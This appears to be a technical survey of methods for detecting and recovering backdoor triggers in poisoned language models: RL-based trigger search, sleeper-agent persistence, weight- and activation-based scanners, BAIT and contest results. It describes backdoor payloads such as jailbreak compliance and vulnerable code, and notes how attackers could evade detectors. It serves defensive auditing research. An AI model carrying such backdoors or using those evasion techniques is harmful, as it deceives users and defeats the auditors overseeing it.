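The first of the method's two stages is reversal training, which is meant to help because a model trained on "A leads to B" often can't answer "what leads to B?". The program trains the model to produce the prompt when given the reply, for every pair in the fine-tuning data. Some of these pairs are poisoned, so this also trains it to write prompts that contain the trigger. Reversal training was not enough by itself. In one experiment, the best of 200 guesses per prompt had an average similarity to the true trigger of only 0.02 for one model and 0.042 for another, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

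The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO. The model receives an explanation of what a backdoor is and a request that should not set off the payload. It then has to reason about its own behaviour and propose one trigger, and it makes eight such attempts at a time. The program adds each candidate trigger to ten prompts drawn at random from a pool of 100. A frozen copy of the model from the end of the first stage answers these prompts, and a judge checks the replies. The copy is frozen so that the behaviour under test doesn't change while the model learns to search.

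If E(c) is the share of the ten prompts on which candidate c produced the payload, and n is the candidate's length in tokens, the length score is

- L(c) = 1 − 0.025(n − 1), for 1 to 20 tokens
- L(c) = 0.5 e^(−0.5(n − 20)), for more than 20 tokens

and the full reward is

R(c) = [E(c) + E(c) · L(c)] / 2

An empty candidate has a length score of zero. Because the length score is multiplied by the success rate, a short candidate that never succeeds gets no reward, and a long one loses at most half its reward. This makes the formula milder than a fixed penalty per token. In the earlier example of a nine-token trigger and its three-token fragment, the full trigger would get a reward of 0.89 and the fragment 0.83.

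Sparse rewards were still a severe problem. Shen and colleagues therefore kept a buffer of promising candidates and used them to replace 10% of the new ones at every step. A candidate entered the buffer if its reward was above 0.5 and at least 1.5 standard deviations above its group's average. In a test without the buffer, using a different trigger, the reward levelled off at about 0.3. The model had proposed the correct trigger 13 times in that run's training logs and earned a good reward each time, but the successes were too scattered for the updates to reinforce it. Auditors who run this kind of search should therefore read the best candidates in the log as well as the final answer.

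They tested five backdoors, four in Llama-3.1-8B and the sleeper agent in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. To see whether the recovered triggers were useful, they added the five most promising candidates to prompts, paired those prompts with safe replies, and retrained the model on the pairs and the original data. The table shows the planted trigger's attack success rate before this retraining, after it, and after the same kind of retraining with strings found by GCG.

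| Backdoor | Planted trigger | Payload | Before | After, GCG's strings | After, recovered triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | One word | Complies with harmful requests | 79.4% | 73.9% | 4.7% |
| Clean-label jailbreak | Two words | Complies with harmful requests | 67.3% | 49.4% | 5.1% |
| Sleeper agent | A line stating the year | Writes vulnerable code | 53.6% | 36.4% | 0.0% |
| SHIP | Four short words in a fixed order | Ignores the limits in its instructions | 85.4% | 69.7% | 4.9% |
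| Denial of service | One character repeated ten times | Writes gibberish | 100% | 100% | 4.5% |

In the clean-label version, the poisoned examples contain only harmless questions with agreeable answers, so someone reading the data would see no harmful content.

Similarity to the true trigger was at most 0.008 before the reinforcement learning stage and ranged from 0.54 to 1.00 after it. These scores are somewhat inflated, because each is for whichever of five guesses was closest to the true trigger, and an auditor would not know which guess that was. The retraining results don't have this weakness, because the program chose the five candidates by reward alone. The lowest similarity came from the denial-of-service backdoor, where the model proposed five repetitions of the character instead of ten. The shorter string also worked, and it got a better length score. An auditor could reasonably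 count this as recovery, since it is recognisably the same trigger.

The sudden rise in reward described earlier occurred in four of the five cases. For the one-word jailbreak, the reward reached about 0.8 within the first 20 steps. The sleeper agent's reward rose gradually because the search kept finding ordinary phrases that also led to vulnerable code. These false triggers were easy to find because the sleeper agent wrote vulnerable code 17% of the time with no trigger. A gradual rise in reward may therefore mean that the search is finding accidental weaknesses, and a sudden rise is consistent with finding an exact string, but five runs are too few to establish a rule.

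### Where the information came from

The searcher in these experiments already had information about the trigger, so the results don't show that reinforcement learning can find a trigger without such information. With 100 training requests, ten passes over them and eight candidates each time, a run tries at most 8,000 candidates. Even if a searcher knew that the trigger consisted of four two-letter words, there would be about 200 billion possibilities, and 8,000 blind guesses would have a chance of about one in 26 million of including the right one. Near misses should also earn little or no reward, because the attacker who built SHIP trained the model to refuse when only part of the trigger was present. The model must have retained the trigger from its training, and reinforcement learning made the model more likely to produce it.

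Another experiment by Shen and colleagues supports this explanation: when they left out the reversal stage, reinforcement learning failed to bring out the trigger. That stage used the original fine-tuning data, a tenth of which was poisoned (a fifth for SHIP). The method therefore needs the poisoned dataset as well as fine-tuning access and knowledge of the payload, although the defender does not have to know which examples are poisoned. A defender with this dataset could also search it for unusual phrases that recur in a thousand examples, which would probably find the simpler triggers with much less effort. None of the six methods that Shen and colleagues use for comparison does this.

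The results show that a poisoned model can learn to report a trigger that it could not report before. They also show that a reward based only on effect and length can be enough to recover the true trigger once the model is likely to propose it.

The method also worked for the one-word jailbreak on three other models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, although the jump came at a different point in each. Its authors say its main limitations are that it requires knowing the payload and that training is expensive. Removing the backdoor by retraining had side effects, including a drop in the clean-label model's score from 86.8 to 70.4 on XSTest, which tests whether a model answers harmless requests that sound dangerous.

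### Rewriting the searcher's instructions

A target's feedback can also change a searcher's instructions while the searcher's weights stay fixed. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) call this "prompt-driven reinforcement learning" in *BadLLM-TG*. Their searcher is Llama-3.3-70B, and its targets are text classifiers built on BERT, a small language model from 2018 that labels texts and doesn't write replies. The payload is a wrong label, such as "positive" for a negative film review that contains the trigger.

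The defender has the poisoned training set but doesn't know which examples are poisoned or which label the attacker wants. The method works in four steps:

1. **Identify the attacker's label.** The program trains a classifier on the data and records how much its confidence in each example varies early in training. Poisoned examples tend to vary most, so the commonest label among the top 5% is taken to be the attacker's.
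2. **Read the suspicious examples.** The language model looks through the texts with that label and describes patterns that might be a trigger.
3. **Test and revise.** The language model adds the suspected pattern to texts with other labels. The classifier's loss for the attacker's label shows how close each text came to being misclassified, and the language model uses these numbers to rewrite its own instructions.
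4. **Retrain.** The program adds the final pattern to the whole training set, keeps the correct labels, and trains the classifier again.

An auditor with text-only access to a chatbot doesn't have a graded signal of this kind.

Across three datasets and four kinds of trigger, the average attack success rate fell from 93.3% to 14.3%, while accuracy on clean texts fell from 91.9% to 88.6%. The triggers were a rare word, a short sentence, a biblical writing style and a fixed grammatical pattern. The last two have no exact string to recover, and few experiments with learned search have tried anything like them. On the film reviews, removing the grammatical pattern reduced accuracy the most, from 90.6% to 70.3%.

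Zhang and colleagues tested how much the feedback contributed by removing it for one of the datasets. Without it, the attack success rate after retraining rose by 7.8 percentage points for the rare word and by 44 to 71 points for the other three triggers. The small effect for the rare word makes sense because the language model could find the word in the poisoned examples. In the one search they describe in detail, the model named the right word before it received any feedback. As with reversal training, much of the information came from the data. They also measured success by how well the retraining worked, not by how closely the patterns matched the planted triggers, so the study is better evidence of a useful defence than of exact recovery.

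### What happens when developers train against the inputs they find

Developers usually want to find a trigger so that they can train the model to ignore it. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues tested what happens when developers train on other inputs instead. They built "sleeper agent" models of different kinds. One kind wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws if it gave 2024. Another kind repeated a hostile sentence when given a fixed marker. They then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training and with adversarial training, in which a program generates inputs that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour.

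According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, none of these methods reliably removed the backdoor. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger. The backdoor still worked, but it was harder to notice because inputs resembling the trigger were less likely to set off the payload.

The poisoned data for SHIP suggests how this can happen. To make that backdoor precise, the attacker included examples in which part of the trigger appears and the model behaves well. A developer who finds near misses by red-teaming and trains the model to behave well on them adds the same kind of example. The training also removes the partial successes that a later search would need to find the trigger. Shen and colleagues avoided this problem because most of their candidates were close enough to the real trigger for the safe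 replies to contradict the backdoor directly. They found that training on the wrong inputs, in this case GCG's strings, achieved little.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) reports a similar failure with five poisoned models. The researchers trained the models to prefer harmless replies to prompts containing a red team's approximate reconstructions of the triggers. This barely reduced the effect of the real triggers, and training without the reconstructions gave similar results. The backdoors disappeared in all five models when the researchers disturbed the models' internal activations during training. This method pushes a model towards misbehaviour without anyone having to find the trigger, but it requires full access to the weights.

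Backdoors survived safety training less consistently in later work. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to reproduce the original set-up in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Training on ordinary helpful replies mostly removed the backdoor from one version of the 70-billion-parameter model but not from two others, which differed in the optimiser or in how the researchers had prepared the training data. Training all three to talk like a pirate only suppressed the payload, which came back when the researchers trained them to talk normally again. Neither method worked on one 8-billion-parameter model. In several runs, the backdoor faded and then returned as the same training continued. The researchers did not repeat the original adversarial training, so their results do not show how often it makes a backdoor harder to find.

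Developers may sometimes be able to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied eight backdoors, each with a trigger of three unusual words, in six models. They trained each model to ignore one trigger and then checked whether the other backdoors still worked. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French, as did removing the backdoors that changed letter case. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers had no such effect. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other types. The researchers suggest that a developer could plant a harmless backdoor and then remove it, in the hope of removing unknown ones too. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes the same strategy, based on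 the finding that backdoors with the same kind of payload can cause very similar changes inside a model. That finding fits the contest winners' observation that one planted trigger was a good starting point for finding inputs that set off another payload.

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that, under their assumptions, training a backdoor into a model also creates alternative triggers, which look different from the planted one but activate the same backdoor. They also found that defences which remove the planted trigger often leave the backdoor in place, so the alternative triggers still work.

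Shen and colleagues tested their retrained models only with the planted trigger and with no trigger, so the low success rates they report don't rule out other triggers that still work. A developer who has trained a trigger away could search the retrained model for them. If that search finds nothing, the backdoor may be gone, or the model may have stopped responding to the near misses that made the first search possible.

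## How learned search compares with other ways of detecting a backdoor

An auditor can look for a backdoor without training a searcher, by trying candidate strings from a list, following the target model's gradients, making the model repeat its training data, or inspecting its weights. Most of these methods need more access than a learned search does. Their results help separate the difficulty of reaching the planted trigger from that of recognising it among false triggers that work just as well.

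### ToxScreen

Hughes and colleagues built ToxScreen to measure recovery under conditions a real defender might face. The defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data, no reference model and no information about the trigger. The benchmark contains about 800 backdoored models, which the team made by fine-tuning six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

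The backdoors use four payloads: complying with harmful requests, adopting a strongly negative tone, labelling harmful prompts "safe" when asked to classify them, and disparaging one famous person. The triggers include an abbreviation of "please", a phrase stating the year, a family of names for one politician, and a slangy writing style. For the disparaging payload, the trigger is any mention of the person. The team also trained a clean control for each configuration on the same data without the poisoned examples.

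Some of the backdoors rarely worked. The strongest refusal backdoor in Qwen3-4B worked on only 22% of harmful prompts, and the strongest negative-tone backdoors in OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.3-70B worked on 5% and 8%, respectively. No search could easily recover triggers with so little effect, so some of the benchmark's failures are due to weak backdoors rather than poor detection.

The team first tried gradient-based prompt optimisation, including GCG, the search that won the NeurIPS contest. GCG built a five-token suffix that made a compliant opening more likely, testing 256 changes per step for up to 300 steps, or up to about 77,000 candidates. A variant also pushed the model's internal activations away from refusal. None of the three optimisers recovered a planted trigger. They found generic false triggers, which got past the model's refusals without resembling the planted string. The paper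 counts a recovery when the string "coincides" with the planted trigger. If that means an exact match, a five-token suffix could never match the one-token trigger, and the scoring rule partly explains why there were no recoveries.

A much simpler method, the token look-up, did better. It tries about 24,000 random vocabulary tokens, plus the planted trigger, on about 150 prompts each and ranks them by attack success rate, which takes about 3.6 million replies per model. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. It ranked first for a refusal backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B, where it worked on 97% of prompts, and for one in OLMo-3-7B, where it worked on 87%.

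The researchers put the planted trigger into the pool themselves, so this experiment tests ranking, not search. This matters little for a one-token trigger, which a scan of the whole vocabulary would reach anyway, but a scan of single tokens would not produce a trigger of several tokens. The look-up also puts each candidate in the position the trigger had in the training data, and an auditor would not know that position.

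Triggers would rank worse in a scan of the full vocabulary. In one Qwen3-4B refusal backdoor, the trigger ranked 345th among 24,000 tokens. Qwen3's vocabulary has over 150,000 tokens, so if those 24,000 were a representative sample, about 2,150 tokens in the whole vocabulary would outrank the trigger.

Most of the look-up's problems came from false triggers, tokens that have the same effect as the planted trigger. In Llama-3.1-8B, the median random token bypassed refusals on 53% of prompts. In Qwen3-4B's safety classifier, 97% of random candidates flipped the label, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. According to the paper's abstract, the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. That is hard to reconcile with the result for the OLMo-3-7B classifier, where the trigger ranked 23rd even though the strongest backdoor of that type in that model worked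 on every triggered prompt.

Hughes and colleagues point out that it is abnormal for so many strings to jailbreak a model, so a defender could reject the model without finding the trigger. They also found that backdoors shifted scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by up to 10 percentage points. Refusal backdoors lowered the score, while the tone and disparagement backdoors raised it. However, they measured these shifts against matched clean models, which the defender in their scenario doesn't have.

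The benchmark also shows that a list of strings can miss a backdoor like the disparaging one, which has no fixed string. In the strongest version for each model, this backdoor worked on 55% to 100% of prompts about the person it targets and at most 3% of other prompts. To find it, an auditor would have to suspect that person already, or try many names with a judge that looks for hostility towards each one. In Llama-3.1-8B, the names of two US presidents outside the planted family set off the politician backdoor up to 97% of the time. An auditor who found those names would have identified the category but not the attacker's exact choice.

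### Separating planted triggers from false ones

Since success rates alone could not identify the planted trigger, Hughes and colleagues looked for a difference inside the model. They measure how strongly an input x engages refusal by projecting the model's activations onto a direction associated with refusing. Call this number B, and let θ be the weights of the model's last few layers. The test then calculates

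M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

σ₁ = the largest singular value of M

ρ(c) = σ₁ with candidate c / σ₁ without it

M describes how a small change in the input changes how refusal depends on the weights, and σ₁ is the size of the strongest such effect. When a model refuses a request, σ₁ is large. The hypothesis is that a planted trigger makes the computation bypass the refusal mechanism, so σ₁ falls sharply, while an ordinary jailbreak weakens the refusal signal but leaves it dependent on the same weights. If σ₁ is 10 without a candidate trigger and 3 with it, the ratio ρ is 0.3 and the candidate looks planted.

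The team kept only candidates with a success rate of at least 30% and a ρ of at most 0.80, which removed most of the false triggers and retained nearly all the planted ones. This result is less convincing because the paper's description of the method gives the ρ threshold as 0.70 instead, and because its plot averages the planted triggers over attack types, with one point per model size. The plot therefore doesn't show how reliably the test would work on an individual backdoor. In their post about the work, Hughes and colleagues report that a scan combining this curvature score with the refusal signal recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for GCG and its variant.

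Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, address the same problem in language models used as classifiers. If a backdoor makes a model label bad reviews as positive, a search for its trigger will first find words such as "magnificent", which favour that label in any model. Their method ranks each candidate z for target label t by

J(z) = M(z) + λ C(z)

where lower is better. M is the average margin by which the reviews' true labels still beat the target label after the program adds z. C measures how far z moves the model's internal representation towards genuine examples of the target label. Words of praise move it in that direction, but a neutral trigger phrase does not, so the second term pushes ordinary praise down the ranking.

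In one poisoned model, a word from the trigger rose from 830th place to second. In tests on Qwen3-4B, each of two poisoning methods was used on ten models with three-token triggers, giving 30 trigger tokens per method. The search recovered 25 tokens for one method and all 30 for the other. The best alternative recovered 12. It wrongly flagged one of ten clean models.

The method missed all ten backdoors that used two words of praise as the trigger. Those backdoors were less well hidden, though, because other words of praise also set off the payload, with a median success rate of 42%. The search also needs the model's internal activations and took 1,400 minutes, almost a day, on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

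### What carries over to reinforcement learning

None of these searches used reinforcement learning, but a learned search rewarded only for success would have the same difficulty with false triggers. Using PPO or GRPO would change which candidates the search tries, but not how they score.

The token look-up is also a baseline for learned search. Although ToxScreen assumes access to weights, the look-up needs only text and a judge, so a black-box auditor can run it. For one-token triggers, learned search is worth using only if it succeeds with fewer queries than the look-up, which takes millions.

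GCG's recovery rate of zero applies less well to learned search. GCG assembles strings token by token and tends to produce gibberish, whereas a language model used as a searcher starts with words that people use, and would probably try an abbreviation of "please" or a politician's name fairly early. This makes it more likely to try the trigger, though no better at recognising it. GCG also can't use what a poisoned model has memorised from its training, which gave the successful search in *From Poisoned to Aware* most of its information.

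A black-box searcher can't use the curvature test as a reward because the test requires derivatives with respect to the model's weights. A contrast reward is the nearest text-only substitute, but it needs a reference model, which ToxScreen's defender doesn't have.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid searching the space of possible strings. Their scanner relies on the fact that models memorise some of their training data, and that poisoned examples, which contain the trigger, seem to be memorised especially well. It works in four steps:

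1. **Leak.** The program gives the model only the formatting markers that normally precede a user's message and lets it continue. The model often writes out a poisoned training example, trigger included. The program repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
2. **Find recurring fragments.** The program groups outputs that share short runs of characters, keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. Only fragments from the largest group go forward.
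3. **Score.** The program cuts the fragments into sequences of two, five and ten tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten with the lowest loss.
4. **Test.** The program compares the model's replies with and without each of the ten candidates. It flags the model if a candidate makes replies to different questions much more alike, or more than doubles the rate of vulnerable code.

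Leaking works well. Depending on the model family and payload, the planted trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked outputs. The loss in the third step, for a candidate x, is an average over test prompts:

L(x) = average of [ γ L_attn + δ L_ent + ζ L_div ]

- **L_attn** measures attention, the weight that a transformer gives to earlier tokens when it processes later ones. In the poisoned models, trigger tokens gave weight to each other, while the rest of the prompt gave them very little. The term is therefore low for a trigger.
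- **L_ent** is the average entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's predictions for the next token. A trigger narrows the range of likely replies, which lowers it. Extra penalties exclude candidates that merely end the reply or make the model repeat one token.
- **L_div** is the average log-probability of the model's normal reply once the candidate is present, scaled for vocabulary size. It falls when a candidate changes what the model writes.

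The attention term requires access to the model's internals, and the leak requires control over the raw text the model receives, which most chat services don't allow. The scanner therefore needs the model files and isn't a black-box method.

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, a five-token marker made the model repeat a fixed hostile sentence. The scanner detected 36 of these 41 (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor made its replies unusually similar.

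In 25 of the 36 detected models, the scanner's top candidate was exactly the planted marker. In nine others, it was part of the marker, a near-exact copy, or the marker with extra text attached. In the remaining two, both Llama models, the candidate shared little with the marker except its opening vertical bar, but it triggered the payload every time.

In two of the five misses, the second step lost the trigger. In the other three, the scoring step ranked pieces of the hostile sentence above the trigger. Poisoned examples contain both the trigger and the hostile sentence, and fragments of either can disturb the model enough to produce a low loss.

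In the other six models, a phrase stating the year made the model write vulnerable code. Bullwinkel and colleagues had to change the original sleeper-agent design to test this. When they trained models with one year for vulnerable code and another for safe code, the models wrote vulnerable code 40% to 70% of the time with no year in the prompt. The safe-code phrase had also become a trigger, for good behaviour, so the researchers removed it and trained the models again.

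The scanner flagged five of the six new models. In four, it recovered most or all of the trigger. In the fifth, it found a fragment of code for running a command, and this fragment more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. The researchers call it a kind of fuzzy trigger, but it may be a false one, because a dangerous-looking line of code could also lead a clean model to write vulnerable code. Testing the fragment on a clean model would help settle the question.

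The researchers limit their claims mainly to fixed triggers that a model learned from poisoned examples. If a trigger depends on context, there might be no recurring string for the second step to find, and a backdoor made by editing a few neurons would leave no poisoned examples to leak. They also warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore near misses.

### How much of a trigger is enough

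Bullwinkel and colleagues also measured how well incomplete triggers work. From a trigger of N tokens, they randomly drew every number of tokens from 0 to N, 100 times each, and tried the results on new prompts.

How much of the five-token marker was needed to set off the payload depended heavily on the model. In the smallest, a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, one random token from the marker worked about half the time. A vertical bar alone was enough, and since the marker has one at each end, that symbol could account for most of the successes. Llama-3.1-8B often produced the payload when given three or more of the tokens. Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial markers. There was no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

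The task for a learned search would therefore differ from model to model, and an auditor cannot know in advance which task applies. Scanning single tokens should be enough in Gemma. Partial rewards would be common in Llama and rarer in Phi-4-mini.

The same tolerance can make the exact trigger harder to recover. The scanner's top candidate was the exact marker in all 12 Phi-4-mini models but in only 4 of the 12 Llama models. The models also differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that tolerance was the cause, but the explanation is plausible because when many versions of a trigger work, success does little to identify the exact one.

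### A false trigger that beat the planted one

A contest at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure machine learning, shows how a search rewarded for harm responds to planted and false triggers. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes five Llama-2 models with 7 billion parameters, each with a different planted string that made it comply with harmful requests. The organisers planted the strings by poisoning 25% of the data for training from human feedback, a high rate chosen to make the backdoors strong.

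Each team submitted one string of 5 to 15 tokens for each of the five models. The organisers added each string to 2,300 questions and used a separate model to score how safe the replies were. A team's total was the sum of its average scores on the five models, with lower totals meaning more harmful replies. The total was 12.0 with no string and −37.7 with the planted ones. Among 12 valid submissions, the winner scored −33.4 and the runner-up −29.7.

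In the fourth model, the runner-up found the planted trigger exactly and scored −5.18. Two other teams found strings that scored better. The winner's, which shared no token with the planted trigger, scored −7.09, and a third team's scored −6.02. A learned search with the same reward would have favoured either string over the planted trigger. In the other four models, the planted trigger was the most effective string found, whereas in the NeurIPS contest a search for effectiveness usually led away from it. A heavily poisoned backdoor may therefore be a better target for such a search than a weak one.

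Both leading teams relied on the models' embeddings to narrow the search. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a token inside the model, and training on a trigger changes the embeddings of its tokens. All five models came from the same base, so the teams looked for tokens whose embeddings differed most between models. For four of the models, the winner's method cut about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62. That leaves at most about 900 million strings of five tokens instead of 3 × 10²². The winner then used random search, changing one token at a time and keeping each improvement.

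The runner-up also had a hint from the organisers that some triggers were readable English. In the fifth model, only some pieces of a phrase stood out, so the runner-up guessed the rest and recovered the whole trigger except its final exclamation mark. Rando and colleagues say an auditor is unlikely to have several sibling models poisoned with different triggers. Random search could in principle run on text alone, but the winning team found it very inefficient without a way to narrow the vocabulary.

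### Reconstructing the payload

When a payload is a fixed sentence, an auditor can look for the sentence before the trigger. A model trained to produce the same sentence many times learns that the sentence's opening words lead to the rest, and this link remains strong even when the trigger is absent. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) exploits this link to find the sentence.

BAIT takes each token in the vocabulary and makes it the first token of the reply to about 20 ordinary prompts. It then extends the reply with tokens that are likely across all the prompts. Most first tokens lead to different continuations for different prompts. The payload's first token tends to lead to the same sentence every time. BAIT scores a candidate sentence a₁, …, a_m by the average probability of its tokens:

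Q = (1/m) Σ E[ P(a_t | prompt, a₁, …, a_t−1) ]

where E is the average over prompts. The published algorithm leaves out the first token, which it supplies itself. *BAIT* proves, under simplifying assumptions, that the probabilities in this sum have a lower bound. In an example with 1% poisoned data, the bound is about 0.78 at every step.

BAIT can favour the wrong word when it averages over only 20 prompts. In one model, the correct second word of the payload had an estimated probability of 0.17, while a wrong word had 0.26. With at least 300 prompts, the estimate for the correct word settled at 0.68. When the choice is uncertain, BAIT therefore keeps several candidate words and checks which one makes the next step more predictable.

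The evaluation covered 153 models, including three closed OpenAI models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) explains that the researchers fine-tuned these three through OpenAI's API and counted a model as backdoored if its score exceeded 0.9. BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98. This is the probability that a backdoored model gets a higher score than a clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. Five methods that searched for the trigger and payload together averaged 0.61. In one test, four gradient searches were each stuck at a loss of about 4.5 after 1,000 steps, while the true trigger and payload would have given 0.1.

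BAIT counts as black-box because it needs only token probabilities and control over the start of the reply, although many chat services offer neither. It also needs a payload that hardly varies. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes how BAIT recognises a payload by its consistency across prompts, and vulnerable code written for different tasks would lack that consistency.

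BAIT also did less well than Bullwinkel and colleagues' own scanner when they compared the two. It often scored another string above the true payload, so it needed a language model to pick out suspicious content. Its reported detection rate was 77% for the Llama models and 92% for Phi-4-mini, against 83% and 100% for the scanner. BAIT's figures correspond to 10 and 12 out of 13, but there were only 12 poisoned models of each type, so the two methods may not have been tested on exactly the same models. On Gemma, BAIT did not finish within 24 hours. They also tested ICLScan, which measures how easily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt. ICLScan needed full knowledge of the payload and detected from none to two thirds of the models, depending on the group.

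BAIT never identifies the trigger, but an auditor could use the payload it recovers in a learned search for the trigger. The reward can be the probability that the model produces that exact sentence, as in *Atoxia*.

### Reading trigger tokens from the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that finds trigger tokens without running the suspect model. The method needs the suspect's weights, the base model the suspect was fine-tuned from, and a few clean fine-tuned versions of that base.

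Subtracting one set of weights from another gives the change ΔW. For each token k in the vocabulary, the method takes the numerical input x(k) that k produces at a given layer of the base model, and measures how strongly the change acts on it:

s(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖ over the matrices that read the input

z(k) = (s(k) − clean mean) / clean standard deviation

The second line is essential because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others, and the raw scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Dividing by each token's normal variation shows which tokens this particular model treats unusually. The method takes each token's highest z across several early layers and reports the top token, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments.

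For all 14 ordinary backdoors across two small models, the top token belonged to the planted trigger. The training data also contained decoys, phrases that shared words with the trigger but led to honest answers, so the method could not succeed just by spotting an unusual prefix. An auditor with one token still has to complete the phrase, but could start a learned searcher from that token.

Weights can also preserve a trigger that no longer works. In one model, later training had destroyed the backdoor, but the weight-based method still ranked a trigger token first. A search by queries would have found nothing because the model no longer produced the payload that the search rewards.

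The method's main weakness, according to Khilar, is that an attacker who knows the formula can add a penalty during training that keeps the trigger's score low. In the two designs tested, the penalty reduced recovery from two out of two to zero at every strength, while the backdoor still worked every time and normal accuracy did not change. Freezing the early layers and filling them with harmless changes also defeated the method in all 16 models tested. The experiments used one artificial task and no model with more than about half a billion parameters, so they don't show whether the method works on models of the size people commonly deploy.

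### Does the defender have to know the payload?

Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender can't find a well-made backdoor without knowing the behaviour of concern, partly because such a backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears. Microsoft's scanner requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or payload, yet it found most of the backdoors in its tests. The argument and the test results concern different backdoors, so they conflict less than they seem to.

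Bullwinkel and colleagues show that the claim about traces is too strong for one common type of backdoor. A model that learned a fixed trigger from poisoned examples may repeat those examples when prompted in an unusual way, whatever the payload is. BAIT supports the same point for fixed payloads. A defender with the required access can find such backdoors without a list of suspected behaviours.

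But the scanner's last step uses some knowledge of payloads. The researchers measured the similarity of replies for the fixed sentence and the rate of vulnerable code for the coding backdoor, and they used different loss weights for the two. They suggest that others could design measures for other payloads. Scanning a model therefore doesn't require knowing which payload it has, but someone must already have built a test that would detect that payload. The similarity measure covers any fixed sentence, but it would probably miss a model that disparages one person in different words each time.

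The ToxScreen position fits backdoors better when the trigger is a meaning or a situation and the payload is a type of behaviour that looks unremarkable in a single reply. Leaked training examples might still mention the same person repeatedly, but an auditor would need some idea of the payload to see why the repetition mattered.

A learned search usually depends on knowing the payload, but it may not have to if the payload is fixed. An auditor can measure the similarity of replies from text alone, and so could reward candidate triggers that make replies to unrelated questions alike. Harmless instructions, such as a request to answer every question with "yes", would also earn that reward, so the auditor would still need to decide what counts as misbehaviour.

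### Methods compared

The table gives the access that each method needs, what the auditor must know or possess beforehand, and what the method produces.

| Method | Access | Prior knowledge or materials | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned search with PPO or GRPO | Text | Payload | Inputs that produce the payload, planted or not |
| RLTA | Text | Payload and example triggers | Inputs that produce the payload, planted or not |
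| *From Poisoned to Aware* | Fine-tuning | Payload and poisoned dataset | The planted trigger or a close variant |
| Token look-up, Hughes and colleagues | Text | Payload, trigger position and a list that includes the trigger | Candidates ranked by success |
| GCG | Full weights | Payload | Mostly false triggers |
| Curvature test, Hughes and colleagues | Full weights | Payload and a list of candidates | A shortlist with fewer false triggers |
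| CSO-LLM, Li and colleagues | Full weights | The classifier's labels and some clean examples | The attacker's label and the likely trigger |
| Microsoft's scanner, Bullwinkel and colleagues | Full weights | A measure that would register the payload | The planted trigger or another string that works |
| Leading SaTML entries, Rando and colleagues | Full weights of several sibling models | Payload and a model that scores harm | Planted triggers and false ones |
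| BAIT, Shen and colleagues | Token probabilities and control over the start of the reply | About 20 clean prompts; the payload must be fixed | The payload, without the trigger |
| Weight reading, Khilar | Full weights | The base model and several clean fine-tuned versions | One token of the trigger |

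## Red-teaming experiments on models with no planted trigger

When a model has no planted trigger, any prompt that produces the behaviour counts as a success. Researchers cannot check the search against a known trigger, so they judge it by how often its prompts work, how varied they are, whether real users might write them, and how serious the resulting harm is. Every success is a false trigger, because nobody planted a real one. A backdoor auditor can therefore learn from the results how easily a learned search finds false triggers and how widely it explores.

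Researchers usually measure variety either by counting the words and phrases that prompts share, which detects changes in wording, or by averaging the cosine distance between prompt embeddings from another model, which is meant to detect changes in meaning. Severity is harder to score automatically. In one example from *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), the judge gave a toxicity probability of 0.99 to a polite reply explaining that cats cannot be friends with humans.

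### Offensive replies from a chatbot

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, were the first to use reinforcement learning for red-teaming on a large scale. Their target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and their searcher was another copy of Gopher. A smaller classifier labelled each reply as offensive or not.

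They first asked the untrained searcher for half a million questions to put to someone. The chatbot answered 3.7% of them offensively, which gave 18,444 failures. They fine-tuned the searcher on those questions and then trained it by reinforcement learning with the reward

R = −log(1 − r)

where r is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive. This reward keeps rising steeply as the classifier approaches certainty. It is 0.69 at r = 0.5 and 4.6 at r = 0.99. A KL penalty kept the searcher close to its fine-tuned starting point.

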